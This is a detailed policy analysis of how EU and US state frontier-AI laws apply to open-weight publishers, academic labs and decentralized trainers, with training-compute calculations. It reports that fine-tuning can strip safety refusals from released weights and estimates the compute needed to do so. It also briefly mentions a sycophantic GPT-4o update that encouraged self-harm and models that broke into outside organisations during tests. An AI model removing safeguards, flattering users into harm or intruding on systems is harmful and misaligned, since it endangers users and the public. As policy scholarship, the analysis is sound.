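# Whether binding frontier AI rules can reach open-weight publishers and decentralized trainers

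## What a binding regime would cover and who might stay outside it

Frontier AI regulation is the body of law, much of it still only proposed, that concerns developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. A binding regime is the part made up of rules on AI development that a state enforces with penalties. The alternative is a voluntary commitment, such as Amodei's (2026) promise in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic, the AI company he heads, would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. No statute required this, and Amodei called on governments to require the same of Anthropic's competitors.

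Proposals for binding law have fairly similar requirements. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* models its rules on aircraft licensing. A qualified third party would test every model above a certain size for dangers in four areas (cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and the automation of AI research), and the government could block a model that failed. His later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), adds embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI systems that build their own successors. Under *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, federal examiners would hold developers to minimum safety standards. These duties would apply only to "a handful of well-resourced frontier developers".

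All of these rules are written for a company that has staff, revenue and a data centre and runs its model on machines it controls, but not everyone who can train a capable model fits that description.

### Weights and open release

A trained model is mostly a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which determine what the model does; *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes them as adjusting how the model prioritises different aspects of its input. Anyone who has the file and enough hardware can run the model and alter it. Many leading companies keep the file on their own servers and sell access to the model, so every request passes through their systems. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the file, but may well keep the training data and code secret. For this reason, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management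 Framework*, prefer "open-weight" to the looser "open source". They are affiliated with Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that itself publishes weights.

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot make the model closed again once others have copies. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o, outsiders found the new version sycophantic and apt to encourage self-harm, and the company restored the old one. It could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way after releasing the weights that August. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) draws this comparison and puts downloads of gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face, a website that stores and distributes models, at over 3 million a month. OpenAI could take down its own page, but existing copies would remain, and anyone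 who had one could post it again.

The developer also loses its safeguards. A user who runs the model at home can switch off a filter that sits outside it. Refusals trained into the weights last longer, but further training on a modest amount of new data (fine-tuning) can remove them, and Casper and colleagues report thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned to do this. In their view, enough fine-tuning undoes any safeguard, so a defence can only make removal harder.

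Amodei wants the state to be able to get an unsafe release "blocked or reversed", and ARI would let officials recall a deployed model in an emergency. A company that runs its own model can comply with a reversal or recall order by turning off the service. An open-weight release can only be blocked, and only before the first download.

However, having a copy of a large model does not mean being able to serve it to many users. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) point out in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that this takes specialised hardware that most people cannot afford. Most of this hardware is in large clusters, where authorities can find it. Although a release cannot be undone, a law that stops it also stops beneficial uses. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patient data elsewhere, safety researchers can study its internals, and speakers of neglected languages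 can adapt it without asking anyone.

### Measuring a training run

Most legislators have chosen training compute to determine which models are large enough to regulate. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100, a processor common in AI training, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed.

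For a language model there is a standard estimate that needs no record of the hardware:

C = 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters (the weights), and D the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training run. The six is the approximate number of operations each parameter requires per token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are used to make the model's prediction, and about four are used to work backwards and find how each weight should change.

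PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports an example from the European Commission's guidelines, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12), or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, matching the Commission's figure. Some 400 A100s could do that in a week at their full rated speed, which they don't sustain in practice. ARI's blueprint starts at 10^26 FLOP, more than a thousand times as much. A model with a trillion parameters would reach that after about 17 trillion tokens. But N counts only the parameters used for each token, and many recent designs use a small part of the network at a time, so a model with a very large total parameter count can still fall well below the threshold.

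Heim and Koessler favour compute as a first filter because it tends to rise with capability, developers can estimate it before training starts, and cloud companies can check it from outside. More compute also costs more, so small developers fall outside the regime without any special exemption. Heim and Koessler count this as an advantage, but that depends on how much harm a small developer can do.

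They concede that the measure is crude. Better algorithms reach the same capability with less compute every year, so a fixed threshold lets through more capable models over time. They would also leave out work done after the main training run, though it can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. The 6ND formula leaves out the same work if D covers only the main run. They therefore want a threshold, such as the EU's 10^25 FLOP, to trigger scrutiny, not to determine what a developer must do.

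### The argument for coercion

The usual case for binding law is a collective-action argument. A developer that moves quickly keeps the customers and revenue it gains, but if its haste ends in catastrophe, its rivals and the public share the loss, so its own share of the risk is small compared with its gain. A developer that slows down bears all of its lost business, while everyone benefits from any added safety. Developers may all prefer that everyone go slowly, yet each may still race, because slowing down alone loses business and achieves little. Promises do not help much when everyone has the same reason to break them. A penalty that applies to every developer does help, because each can slow down knowing that its rivals must do so too.

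*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies the same reasoning to insurance, describing a classic free-rider problem in which one careless developer could devastate the whole industry. But this argument overlooks that a firm that would itself perish in the catastrophe has a selfish reason to be careful. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this incentive. Two firms each choose at every moment how fast to advance, from speed 0 (a pause) to speed 1 (a race), while safety research advances at a fixed speed in between. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits, and the risk does not fall as the gap grows. The firms race if the hazard is low, but if it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium and they hold back without government intervention. At intermediate levels, either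 outcome can sustain itself, and a law might only need to move the firms from racing to restraint. The result depends on each firm seeing what the other has built, and restraint becomes harder to sustain when progress stays hidden for a while.

Their model also shows why the case for coercion seems to need universal coverage. Risk depends on the frontier, which is the higher of the two firms' capabilities. Suppose both firms start level with safety, and a law keeps the first firm level with safety but cannot reach the second, which races. The frontier then pulls away from safety at speed 1 − g, just as it would if both raced. If g is one half, after two years the frontier is ahead of safety by the capability a firm gains in one year of racing. The law has cost the first firm a good deal of profit without lowering the risk.

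Some evidence suggests that outsiders would not hold back voluntarily. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who lagged in a race were more likely to choose the unsafe option. The game was stylised, but most developers outside a regime would probably start from behind. The calculation above, however, assumes an outsider that is level with the leaders and does not depend on them. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* disputes the second assumption, arguing that Chinese developers would also slow down if American ones did, because they would have weaker models to copy from.

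### Three groups that may escape

Open-weight publishers are often ordinary companies, such as Z.AI and, in the case of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI. A court can find and fine them as easily as any other company, at least in their home country. But after release, unlike a closed developer, a publisher has no record of who uses its model and cannot cut anyone off, and other firms may run the same weights commercially. Open-weight models can also come close to closed ones in dangerous capabilities. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI found before release that gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of its closed frontier model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons.

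Universities and nonprofits have an address, officers and a payroll, but they mostly lack revenue and their own data centres, so they train on rented, donated or publicly funded machines. A fine that a large company would treat as a business expense could close a laboratory. The collective-action argument also applies to them only loosely, because it concerns firms pursuing profit, while academics compete for discoveries and reputation, though that competition can be just as fierce. ARI's blueprint would leave out nearly all of them, because it covers only developers that have both reached 10^26 FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A university that reached 10^26 FLOP on donated computing time might not meet the spending threshold.

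Decentralized trainers pool hardware that belongs to many independent contributors. Kryś and colleagues distinguish this from distributed training, in which one company spreads a run over several of its own data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, because a central entity still controls the distributed run. The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model of about 10 billion parameters, on processors on different continents that communicated over ordinary internet connections, using methods that greatly reduce how much data the machines must exchange. An inspector has no single building to visit in such a run. In the purest design, newcomers join without anyone's approval and the network carries on when a machine drops out, so seizing a few machines would not stop the run. No training protocol had achieved this by 2025. A run whose machines have no single owner may still have an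 organiser, such as Prime Intellect, which is a company with investors.

The groups overlap. Decentralized projects generally aim to publish their weights, and a university that does so is an open-weight publisher as well.

### Where the law can act

Between the first training step and an eventual harm there are several people and businesses to whom a state can address a rule:

- The developer. The state can require tests, inspect premises and impose fines, provided that it can identify the developer and has jurisdiction over it.
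- The act of release. A duty to test, or a prohibition, can attach to the moment at which the weights become public. Tse and colleagues want more cautious triggers here than for closed models, because no later control will make up for a mistake.
- The host. Sites such as Hugging Face can remove a model on request or by order, which makes it harder to find but leaves existing copies alone.
- The cloud and chip supplier. A cloud company can identify its customers and report very large jobs, and a government can restrict the export of chips. A developer might split one run into smaller jobs at several cloud companies, and none of them would notice unless they shared information. Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to keep their force, since the new methods spread computation around without reducing the amount of it.
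- The deployer. A business that builds the model into a product has customers and usually a local presence, whoever trained the model.
- The user. Laws against fraud, hacking and the making of weapons apply whichever model the offender used, though often only after the attempt.

Three kinds of rule use these points differently. A release ban forbids anyone to make the weights of certain models available for download, but still lets developers train those models, use them internally and sell access to them. A publication limit restricts papers, code and training recipes that others could use to build a dangerous system. Compute-based coverage places duties on a developer once its training run passes a certain size, regardless of what it shares.

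A university group that publishes a much cheaper way to train a dangerous model, but has never trained a large model, would be subject only to a publication limit. A company that trains a model with 10^26 FLOP and keeps it private would be subject only to compute-based rules. A publisher that posts the weights of a smaller but dangerous model, without explaining how it was made, would violate only a release ban, and only if the ban is based on a model's capabilities rather than its size.

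## The EU AI Act and open-weight publishers

The European Union's AI Act already sets compute-based rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other businesses' products. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The duties begin when someone supplies the model on the European market in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. The guidelines give posting weights to a public repository as an example, so open-weight publishers have no general exemption. The Act relieves some of them of paperwork, but not publishers of the most capable models.

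### What a publisher owes

The duties fall on the provider, which is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A site such as Hugging Face does not become the provider by hosting the file, and for a model built by a consortium the provider is usually the coordinator. Under *Article 53*, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, every provider must:

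- keep technical documentation that the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, can ask to see;
- give documentation to businesses that build the model into their own systems;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

A provider outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative inside it.

Publishers who release a model as free and open source are exempt from the two documentation duties and need not appoint a representative. The reasoning is that published weights, architecture and instructions already make the model fairly transparent. Both copyright duties remain because these materials reveal little about the training data.

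To qualify for the Act's open-source relief, a publisher must let anyone obtain, use, alter and pass on the model without paying. A research-only licence does not qualify, nor does one that requires companies with very many users to ask for separate permission. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence imposes that requirement above 700 million monthly users, so on the Commission's reading even the small Llama 3.1 models get no relief. A publisher may check users' identities, prohibit narrowly defined dangerous uses and sell optional support. It may not charge for commercial use, or offer the model only on its own website while showing advertisements there.

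The Act's relief for openly licensed models does not apply to models with systemic risk, its term for large-scale risks that come from the capabilities of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's published answers on the guidelines, providers of these models must test them adversarially, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

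Some of these duties fit open-weight models badly. A publisher must secure the weights until it releases them, and it must keep reducing risks throughout the model's life even though it loses control of the copies at release. It can, however, test the model before release as well as any other developer.

### Two models on either side of the line

*Article 51*, in the European Commission's text, contains a presumption that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Two well-known open-weight models fall on opposite sides of this line. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B uses all of its 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion. The 6ND formula gives:

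DeepSeek-V3: 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Llama 3.1 405B: 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3's training compute is a third of the threshold, and Llama's is almost four times the threshold. The DeepSeek result depends on counting only the active parameters. Putting the model's full 671 billion parameters into the formula would give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the threshold. The guidelines define the parameter count as the total, but they offer the formula only for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. For other designs, the provider counts the operations performed in training, and parameters that are inactive for a given token add almost none.

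Estimation error could not bring DeepSeek's training compute up to 10^25 FLOP either. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30 per cent, but DeepSeek would have had to train on about 45 trillion tokens, three times as many as it used, to reach that level.

If the same provider trains a model further, the Commission regards the result as the same model and adds the new compute to the old. It also adds the compute used to generate private synthetic data. In distillation, a smaller model learns from a "parent" model, and the Commission leaves out the compute used to train the parent, so a capable model can stay below the threshold. Suppose a parent with 400 billion parameters generates a trillion tokens of private training text for a smaller model. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so the smaller model's total rises by 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^12,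 or 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Training the parent may have taken fifty times as much compute, but none of that is added to the smaller model's total.

Neither DeepSeek-V3 nor Llama 3.1 405B has to comply yet. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027, and the guidelines apply this deadline to the model's whole lifecycle. A provider that keeps improving an old model without starting a new one appears to keep the later deadline.

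### Compute as a trigger

The Act uses its compute threshold as an early warning. A provider must estimate training compute before the main training run and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP. A capability test cannot give notice this early because the model does not exist yet.

Heim and Koessler's 2024 defense of compute thresholds relied partly on the tendency of capability to rise with compute. Llama 3.1 405B, released that July, roughly fit this pattern, as it was among the largest and most capable open-weight models. DeepSeek-V3, released that December, used less than a tenth of the compute but beat Llama on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests. If the two are about equally capable, a rule that presumes systemic risk in Llama but not in DeepSeek-V3 separates them by training efficiency more than by danger.

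Lowering the threshold would not help much. A threshold of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would cover DeepSeek-V3, but also Llama 3.1 70B, which took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train and is no longer near the frontier. Any threshold low enough to cover dangerous models trained efficiently would also cover harmless ones trained inefficiently. Article 51 requires the Commission to revise the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but the right direction is not obvious. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while a rising frontier is a reason to raise it if the threshold is meant to cover only the most advanced models.

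Under Article 51, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria, in Annex XIII, include benchmark results and the number of registered business users. The number of registered users will often understate the reach of an open-weight model, since people can download it without registering.

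Designation formally answers the objection, but it is likely to come too late for open-weight models. A provider whose model crosses the compute threshold has the extra duties immediately, while a designated provider has them only once the Commission informs it of the decision. The Commission will seldom have good evidence of what a model can do before people are using it. The provider of a closed model can add the required safeguards after some months of use without them, but the provider of an open-weight model would begin its mandatory risk assessment after releasing the weights, too late for the assessment to inform the release.

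The Commission treats "most advanced" as a level that moves with the frontier. A provider above the threshold can therefore argue that its model has fallen too far behind to pose systemic risk, although the provider bears the burden of proof and cannot cite its safeguards as evidence. A moving level makes sense for supervising the leading developers, but less sense for preventing biological or cyber misuse, because a model that trails by a year is about as useful to an attacker as the leading model was a year earlier.

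Training compute remains a reasonable first filter, but the Act gives the Commission no equally early warning of strong models trained with less compute. The notification rule depends on the compute threshold, so a provider that expects to stay below it does not have to tell the Commission that a strong open-weight model is coming.

### Research models and modified models

The Act exempts much research. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that models used for research, development or prototyping fall outside the definition of a general-purpose model until they are placed on the market. Article 2(6) separately excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A university can therefore train a model of any size and study it internally without taking on the duties above.

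A research laboratory's position is less clear once it publishes a model. The exclusion for prototypes ends when the model is placed on the market. A laboratory that posts weights for other scientists could argue that it has not done this, because it is not engaged in a commercial activity. The guidelines list uploading a model to a public repository as a typical case of placing it on the market, with no exception for academics, but they also say that each case needs its own assessment. After a public consultation, the Commission raised the mark of a general-purpose model to 10^23 FLOP because several of the smaller models it had used as examples came from academic groups and research nonprofits.

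Companies can rely on the exclusion for prototypes too, but only until the model is on the market. If a firm keeps a model to itself but uses it in a process that is essential to a service it sells, or that affects the rights of people in the EU, the Commission considers the model to be on the market.

Many more people modify open-weight models than train them from scratch. Under the guidelines, a modifier normally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. That cutoff is 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 and about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, the latter being above the threshold for systemic risk. If the modifier cannot determine or estimate the original model's training compute, the cutoff is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other.

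Removing a model's safeguards takes far less compute than this. For fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on 100 million tokens of harmful examples, the formula gives 6 × (405 × 10^9) × 10^8, or about 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP. That is about one fifty-thousandth of the compute that would make the person doing it a provider. A single A100 processor could perform that many operations in nine days at its rated speed, but the model does not fit in one processor's memory, so the work would require several.

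The Commission defends the high figure by arguing that most adaptations are harmless and that only a very large one changes the model's risks in ways the original provider could not foresee. This seems to imply that the original provider should foresee the risks of smaller adaptations. A publisher whose model has systemic risk would then have to assess the model as it would be if a hostile user trained away its refusals. This requirement is sensible, and perhaps the most important one the Act places on open-weight publishers, but it is inferred from the guidelines and applies only to models that are above the systemic-risk threshold or have been designated.

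The Act can still apply to someone who modifies a model using a great deal of compute. A developer who starts from DeepSeek-V3's weights has to count the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train them, so another 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about twice what DeepSeek used, would bring the new model to the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

### Recalling a model that people have downloaded

The strongest power over a model is in *Article 93*, in the European Commission's text. The Commission may ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The AI Office can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and if the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding. A spokesman described withdrawal and recall as measures for extreme cases, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), relaying a report by the German technology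 site Heise.

If the Commission had demanded the withdrawal of DeepSeek-V3 a month after its release, DeepSeek could have deleted its official copy, closed its own service to European users and stopped supplying them with updates. This would have had some effect, because many people use a model through its developer's service and never download it, and a European business might hesitate to build a product on a model the Commission had forced off the market. But people who already had copies could have kept using them.

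The Act also gives the Commission little power over people who repost a withdrawn model, because Article 93 is addressed to providers. Someone who reposts the file did not develop the model and was not the first to supply it, so they do not fit the definition of a provider. Neither does the site that hosts the copy. A demand for better safeguards is similarly weak, because the old version can keep circulating after the provider publishes a corrected one.

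The Commission's best opportunity to act is therefore between notification and upload, when it can ask the provider questions. The guidelines also encourage informal cooperation during training. However, the Act has no licensing step, so a provider that has notified the Commission and carried out its own assessment can publish the weights without waiting for approval.

### Providers with no office in Europe

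The Act applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are established. Most foreign providers must appoint an authorised representative in the EU, which gives the Commission someone within its jurisdiction to deal with. The open-source exemption removes this requirement for models below the systemic-risk threshold, so a foreign publisher of a model just under it may have no representative in the EU, and the Commission would have to write to the publisher abroad.

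Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for any provider with a turnover below €500 million, including a laboratory with hardly any revenue, though the Commission can set a lower sum. Collecting a fine is harder than setting one. If a company sells subscriptions or cloud services in Europe, authorities can seize payments to it, and it risks losing customers. But a publisher with no revenue or assets there can ignore a fine with little consequence, unless its own government agrees to help collect it.

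A publisher can also state clearly that its model is not for use in the EU. If a business then builds the model into a product and sells that product in Europe, the business becomes the provider and takes over the duties. This gives the Commission a party it can reach, but the business may have to document training it did not carry out and cannot inspect. A private user who downloads the same weights places nothing on the market and has no such duties.

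### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission's powers to demand information, test models, require changes and impose fines took effect on 2 August 2026. According to *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission prefers technical talks with providers and reserves its formal powers for cases in which talks are not enough.

The AI Office has a small staff for this work. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports a total of 145 people, including 34 on the regulation and compliance team and 38 on the AI safety team. The Commission has proposed adding 38 more, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommends at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models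 alone. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigned for early use of the new powers, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. That is probably right with so few staff, though it leaves less time for finding efficient models that might deserve designation.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. An article on the legal news site Mondaq gives 29 August, but that cannot be right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on Wednesday 26 August, quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, as saying that the Commission had used these powers for the first time that week.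 Mondaq may have confused the date of the requests with that of a LinkedIn message Virkkunen posted at the weekend, which Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) quotes.

The requests required some developers of the most advanced models to explain how they protect their models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Virkkunen told Euractiv that these companies had not published a training summary or had not answered informal inquiries. The open-source relief leaves both copyright duties in place, so the copyright questions could also go to open-weight publishers that trained their models with far less than 10^25 FLOP. A company that ignores a request gets a second one, and it can be fined if it ignores that too.

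The Commission has not published a list of recipients, but a spokesman told MLex, a regulatory news service, that they were in the United States, Europe and Asia. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported on 11 October that they included Chinese companies and that the Commission was reviewing the replies. Three days later Euronews named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of requests about models that had broken into outside organisations during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post summarising the Euronews report, adds that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to those incidents.

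Meta has refused to sign the code of practice, a voluntary document that providers can follow to show compliance. It has the same legal duties as a company that signed, but it must demonstrate compliance in some other way and, according to the guidelines, may receive more requests for information. Meta did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether it had received one in August. It has until August 2027 to bring Llama 3.1 405B into compliance, but any general-purpose model it has placed on the EU market since August 2025 has no grace period.

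The signatories that Soares lists are American companies and the French firm Mistral. A Chinese publisher that has not signed is in the same legal position as Meta, but it may have much less business in Europe to protect. DeepSeek also has until August 2027 to bring V3 into compliance. If the licence meets the Commission's conditions and the model avoids designation, DeepSeek will then need only to adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data and cooperate with the Commission when asked.

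## American state laws and the treatment of universities and nonprofits

American rules on frontier models come mainly from the states. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law with a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. All three laws derive from a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. That bill would have let the state punish any private developer for an unsafe release of weights, whatever the developer's income. The later laws mostly require disclosure, and their heavier duties apply only to developers with large revenues.

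### The bill California vetoed

California's *SB 1047* (2024) would have covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million. Developers would have had to calculate the cost at average cloud prices, so a university training on a free public machine would have been treated the same as a company paying for every hour. An Nvidia H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at its rated speed. If a run achieves 40 per cent of that, 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million processor-hours, which cost $140 million at $2 an hour. If the price fell below about $1.44 an hour, the bill would no longer have covered a model just over the compute threshold, even though the model would be no less dangerous. A state agency would have revised the compute threshold every year from 2027, but the $100 million threshold would only have risen with inflation.

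An earlier version of SB 1047 also covered models that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well as one above the threshold, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* analysis. The legislature dropped this test, which might have covered efficiently trained models.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. Before release, it would have had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

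These duties extended to derivatives, meaning copies and modified versions of the model. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost above $10 million, became a developer themselves. Below that level, the original developer still had to take reasonable care that derivatives did not cause critical harm. However, the definition of a derivative includes a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, it leaves out the cheap fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals, which was almost certainly unintended. The developer's testing procedure still had to address every kind of modification, including the removal of safeguards.

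The shutdown duty applied only to training and to copies the developer controlled, so a publisher did not have to disable copies that others had downloaded. Operators of large computing clusters also had to identify any customer using enough compute to train a covered model, and be able to shut off the machines on which that customer trained or ran models. A cluster meant machines on a data-centre network faster than 100 gigabits per second, which excluded volunteers' computers on ordinary internet connections.

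Meta and many academics opposed the bill. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in *Fortune* in August 2024 that developers would hesitate to build on a model that someone else could switch off. This objection was weak, because the final bill gave the original developer no such power over other people's copies. The objection to making developers responsible for derivatives of their models was stronger. No known safeguard survives enough fine-tuning, so a publisher whose model was dangerous without its safeguards might have had to keep the weights private to comply, while a closed developer could have sold access to an equally capable model behind filters.

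This amounts to a release ban for some models, but that seems reasonable where the likely harm is mass casualties. It is harder to defend where nobody can tell in advance whether the model is dangerous, and a publisher would have had to guess whether a court would later decide it had taken enough care. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, a university or nonprofit would have faced the same maximum penalties as Meta, which were 10 per cent of the market cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30 per cent for a repeat. For a training run with $140 million of compute, those penalties would have been $14 million and $42 million, plus damages.

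Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 over concerns about which models it covered (Foley & Lardner, 2024). He argued in his veto message that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the large and expensive ones. The laws that followed do not cover smaller models either.

### SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315

Newsom signed the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) exactly a year after the veto. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a negotiated rewrite of it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The rewrite, the New York Legislature's *S. 8828*, takes much of its wording from SB 53. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which became law on 6 July 2026, does too.

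All three laws define a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The laws address catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The Illinois penalties in the table come from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

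| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute test | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^26 FLOP |
| Revenue test for large developers | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Duties of every frontier developer | Short report at release; no misleading statements about catastrophic risk; incident reports within 15 days; protection of whistleblowers | Short report at release; no misleading statements about catastrophic risk; incident reports within 72 hours | Short report at release; no misleading statements about catastrophic risk; incident reports within 72 hours; protection of whistleblowers |
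| Further duties of large developers | Published safety framework; summaries of risk assessments | As in California, plus a disclosure statement every two years | As in California, plus a yearly disclosure statement and, from 2028, a yearly independent audit |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
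| Exemption for academic research | None | Accredited New York colleges and universities; the Empire AI consortium | None listed by Morrison Foerster |

Publishing weights counts as deployment under all three laws, because each defines "deploy" to include making a model available for modification or copying. Sharing a model mainly so that others can evaluate or develop it is not deployment, and Illinois also excludes sharing mainly for research. A laboratory that gives its weights to a few outside scientists could rely on this exception, but an unrestricted public download would be hard to fit within it.

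None of the three laws forbids a release. SB 1047 would have left a court to decide whether the risk was unreasonable, while its successors require large developers to write a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Each developer chooses which assessment results would stop a release, and the state can penalise developers that break the rules they set for themselves.

The laws also place few duties on people who alter a published model. California and New York count a developer as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. Someone who downloads a frontier model and removes its refusals with a few processors uses far less. Developers who distill models can also fall outside the laws. The original RAISE Act covered distilled models, but the rewrite dropped them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes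 AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

Incident reporting is also less useful for open weights. One kind of reportable incident is unauthorised access to or modification of weights that results in injury or death, but most access to and modification of an openly licensed model is authorised. The publisher must still report a catastrophe involving its model, but it has no usage records and may learn of the catastrophe from the news.

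### Three developers above the threshold

Suppose a large company, a nonprofit and a group of universities each train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and publish the weights, so that each model is available in all three states.

The company has revenues of several billion dollars, so every duty in the table applies to it. It must publish its framework, summarise its risk assessments when it posts the weights, and regularly send the authorities summaries of any assessments of risks from internal use. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights, but the company may still release them. In New York it must also file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The New York Legislature's *A. 9449*, the other chamber's version of the rewrite, sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file. The fines are small for a company of this size. At the prices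 used above, its training run cost about $280 million, and California's maximum penalty for one violation is less than half a per cent of that.

The nonprofit relies on grants and donated computing time. It must publish a short report giving its website, a contact, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. An ordinary model card, the summary that developers usually post with a model, can satisfy this requirement. The nonprofit must also avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and report serious incidents. But it need not assess that risk, and neither California's law nor New York's sets a civil penalty for a small developer that ignores these duties. Under California's whistleblower rules, however, an employee can sue a frontier developer of any size over retaliation. A prosecutor might also try to use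 the state's general law against unlawful business practices.

The statutes do not define gross revenues, so it's unclear whether donations count. A charity normally reports gifts as revenue in its accounts, so $600 million from a foundation in one year might put it over the revenue threshold. Donated processor time is harder to classify. The nonprofit must also add the revenues of any company that controls it or that it controls, but not those of a donor without control.

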